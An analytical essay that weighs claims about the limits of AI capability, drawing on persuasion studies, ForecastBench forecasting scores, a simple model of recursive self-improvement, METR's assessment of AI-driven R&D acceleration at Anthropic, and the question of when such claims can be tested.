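Few of these arguments lead to testable predictions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made two in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think much of the remaining error in some fields is due to chance, and people are already close to the limit. They predict that AI will "not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They predict the same for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

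The condition about self-interest matters when we compare Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction with *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026). In that study, AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. People usually give up nothing when they change an opinion, so the result with the debaters hardly bears on the prediction as worded. The donations are more relevant because the donors gave up money. But a donor may be glad to have given, unlike someone who hands her savings to a fraudster, so Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly say that their exact prediction still stands.

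Their reason for making it looks much weaker. If professional canvassers had been close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve, no system could have been nearly three times as effective. This is good evidence that there was a wide margin above canvassers at one kind of persuasion, but not that persuasion has no bound. For example, if canvassers got donations from a fifth of the people they spoke to, no system could get donations from more than five times as many.

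An earlier study led by Kobi Hackenburg, with nearly 77,000 participants, found in 2025 that the most persuasive models made the most factual claims in a conversation. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The models' advantage therefore seems to come from producing many relevant claims quickly, which is an advantage in speed and memory, the only kind that Deutsch allows.

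Forecasting is easier to score. Researchers often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who knew the true probability p of every event would still have an average score of

p(1 − p)

because some unlikely things happen.

In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from ForecastBench, its running comparison of people and language models. Adjusted for question difficulty, the scores were 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, where lower is better. The best models had been improving by about 0.016 a year, which would close the gap around the end of 2026. In a separate contest that year, professional forecasters on the website Metaculus still clearly outperformed AI systems. These results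 support Narayanan and Kapoor, but the models were much weaker than the best ones now. Their prediction rules out only a meaningful AI lead, so a tie would also be consistent with it. ForecastBench includes questions about prices and economic data, so a proper test would have to look at the geopolitical questions separately.

A clear lead over the best human teams would show that people had not reached the limit. If a system scored 0.05 on a large set of questions on which those teams scored 0.08, at least 0.03 of the human error would have been avoidable. If successively better systems all stayed near 0.08 instead, chance would become a likely explanation for the remaining error. A perfect forecaster would score about 0.08 if the more likely outcome had a 91% chance on every question.

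### When does self-improvement speed up?

Good's intelligence explosion requires more than a machine that can improve itself. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes the loop of recursive self-improvement (RSI) that people worry about, in which a model that does a large share of the research makes its successor arrive sooner, and the successor then does an even larger share. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, writing for METR in July 2026, discussed a paper that models whether such feedback could sustain itself.

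A simple version needs two numbers. Suppose each generation of AI is twice as good as the last by some measure. Let x be how many times more research the next doubling takes than the last one did, since researchers use up the easy ideas first. Let y be how many times more research gets done each month with the better AI. Then

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × x/y

The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

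| x/y | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9.6 months | 4.9 months | 1.6 months | Accelerates |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | Continues at a steady pace |
| 1.25 | 15 months | 29 months | 89 months | Fades |

With x/y at 0.8, the doublings shorten so quickly that the formula predicts infinitely many of them in 12/(1 − 0.8) = 60 months. No physical system can do that, so x/y must rise at some point, but we can't calculate when from the formula. The explosive case is therefore consistent with capability levelling off after three doublings or after thirty.

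Chollet is right that ideas get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping the density of computer chips doubling every two years took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Spread over about 21 doublings, that means each doubling took roughly 1.15 times as much effort as the one before, so x is about 1.15. If AI research became harder at the same rate, progress would accelerate if each doubling of AI sped up research by more than about 15%. Growing difficulty alone therefore doesn't rule out an explosion. But AI research may get harder much faster than chip design did, and nobody has a reliable estimate of x for it.

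A bottleneck can end the acceleration even while AI keeps improving. Write f for the share of the work that AI speeds up and k for how many times faster that share becomes. The overall speed-up is

1 / (1 − f + f/k)

If AI speeds up 80% of the research work, making that part 10 times faster speeds up the whole by a factor of 3.6. Making it 100 times faster gives 4.8, and the overall speed-up can never exceed 5. Once that part is very fast, a better AI hardly changes the overall pace. Ideas are still getting harder to find, so each doubling of capability then takes longer than the last. The remaining 20% might be experiments that need scarce chips. It would limit progress less if AI learned to do that work too, or to reach the same conclusions with fewer experiments.

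### METR's study inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest anyone has come to measuring this loop. It is the source of the estimate that changed many forecasts in November. METR's staff spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's data on training, staffing and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

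Their main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which since October 2025 has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This estimate depends heavily on unreleased models. As Zvi notes, someone who saw only the released ones could argue that there had been a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and no lasting change of pace.

The figure depends on how the analysts calculate it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's alternative choices gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. One explanation METR offers is that the scores of Anthropic's early models were too low. If those models really improved by 10 points a year but their scores rose by only 7.5, a later pace of 15 points a year would look like a doubling when the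 true increase was 50%. The other explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, so the newest models' values are the least certain.

The index covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports METR's warning that progress on "messy" tasks may not have accelerated similarly. Epoch AI expressed the same reservation about the 2024 acceleration. Lewis's objection also applies, because "twice as fast" has a clear meaning only if the index's steps are equal.

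METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, that guess means AI alone has raised it by roughly 80%.

Staff reported far larger effects on their own work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. This is consistent with a doubling of the overall pace if, under the bottleneck formula, 55% of the work became 12 times faster. Making the same 55% only 6 times faster would already multiply the overall pace by 1.8, so a doubling of staff productivity could speed up the company's progress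 only slightly.

The staff may also be wrong. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. When METR (2026) later surveyed people about how much AI added to the value of their work, its own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about that experiment. Earlier in 2026, Todd argued for similar reasons in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that help from AI was probably too small to explain the jump to Mythos.

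Outsiders can't resolve this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check but said that publishing the details would help others speed up AI research. His reason is plausible, since a safety-minded company should not want to spread such methods. But the public still has to rely on one contestable index and METR's word. METR took no payment for the work and was willing to criticise Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

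That threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress through AI-assisted research. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put it just below two and called a higher value plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, but the errors are too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November Anthropic announced it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that its newest released model had not met the threshold. Deciding on a forecast was reasonable, because a clear measurement may come only well after a company has passed the threshold.

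A single doubling of the pace can't show whether x/y is below 1. The pace might stay at twice its old level if AI already does all the research work it can. It might also double again, or fall back as ideas get harder to find. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study and it isn't confident in the current one. It also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Similarly, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote on 30 November that no AI can build its successor today but that one might before long.

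To learn more about x/y, METR would have to repeat the measurement over several generations of models. Even a long run of accelerating progress would show how fast capability was rising but not how high it could go.

### When "the limit is only in our measurement" can't be wrong

People who believe that AI capability is almost unbounded often say that a poor result reflects only a limit of our measurement. This can be a good scientific claim about a particular test, because it predicts that a specific change will raise the score. OpenAI's complaint about the ARC-AGI-3 harness was such a claim, and it would have been wrong if GPT-5.6 Sol's score had stayed at 13% after the changes.

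The claim becomes unfalsifiable when someone applies it to every possible result. On Harding and Sharadin's definition of "can", it then means that a suitable setup exists somewhere. The philosopher Karl Popper pointed out that we can prove a claim of this form by finding an example, but can never refute it by failing to find one.

Limiting the search makes such a claim testable. For example, someone could predict that a given model will solve half of a fixed set of tasks within a year, using any harness and at most ten times the present budget. If the model doesn't, the prediction was false. They can then make a new prediction with a larger budget, but if they raise the budget after every failure, no result could show that their claim is false.

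People who think the limits are real can protect their view in the same way, by declaring after each success that the task never required real intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly avoided this by naming their tasks in advance. But "meaningfully outperform" is vague enough that they could still dismiss some successes, which they could prevent by saying how large a lead in Brier score would count.

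The claim that AI capability has "almost no bound" is harder to test than any of these claims. A failure may result from the test conditions, and even if a model succeeds, there could always be a bound slightly higher up. Supporters would have to derive a prediction that could turn out false, such as that x/y will stay below 1 for the next five generations of models, or that AI's lead over the best human teams will keep growing in forecasting, medicine and engineering.
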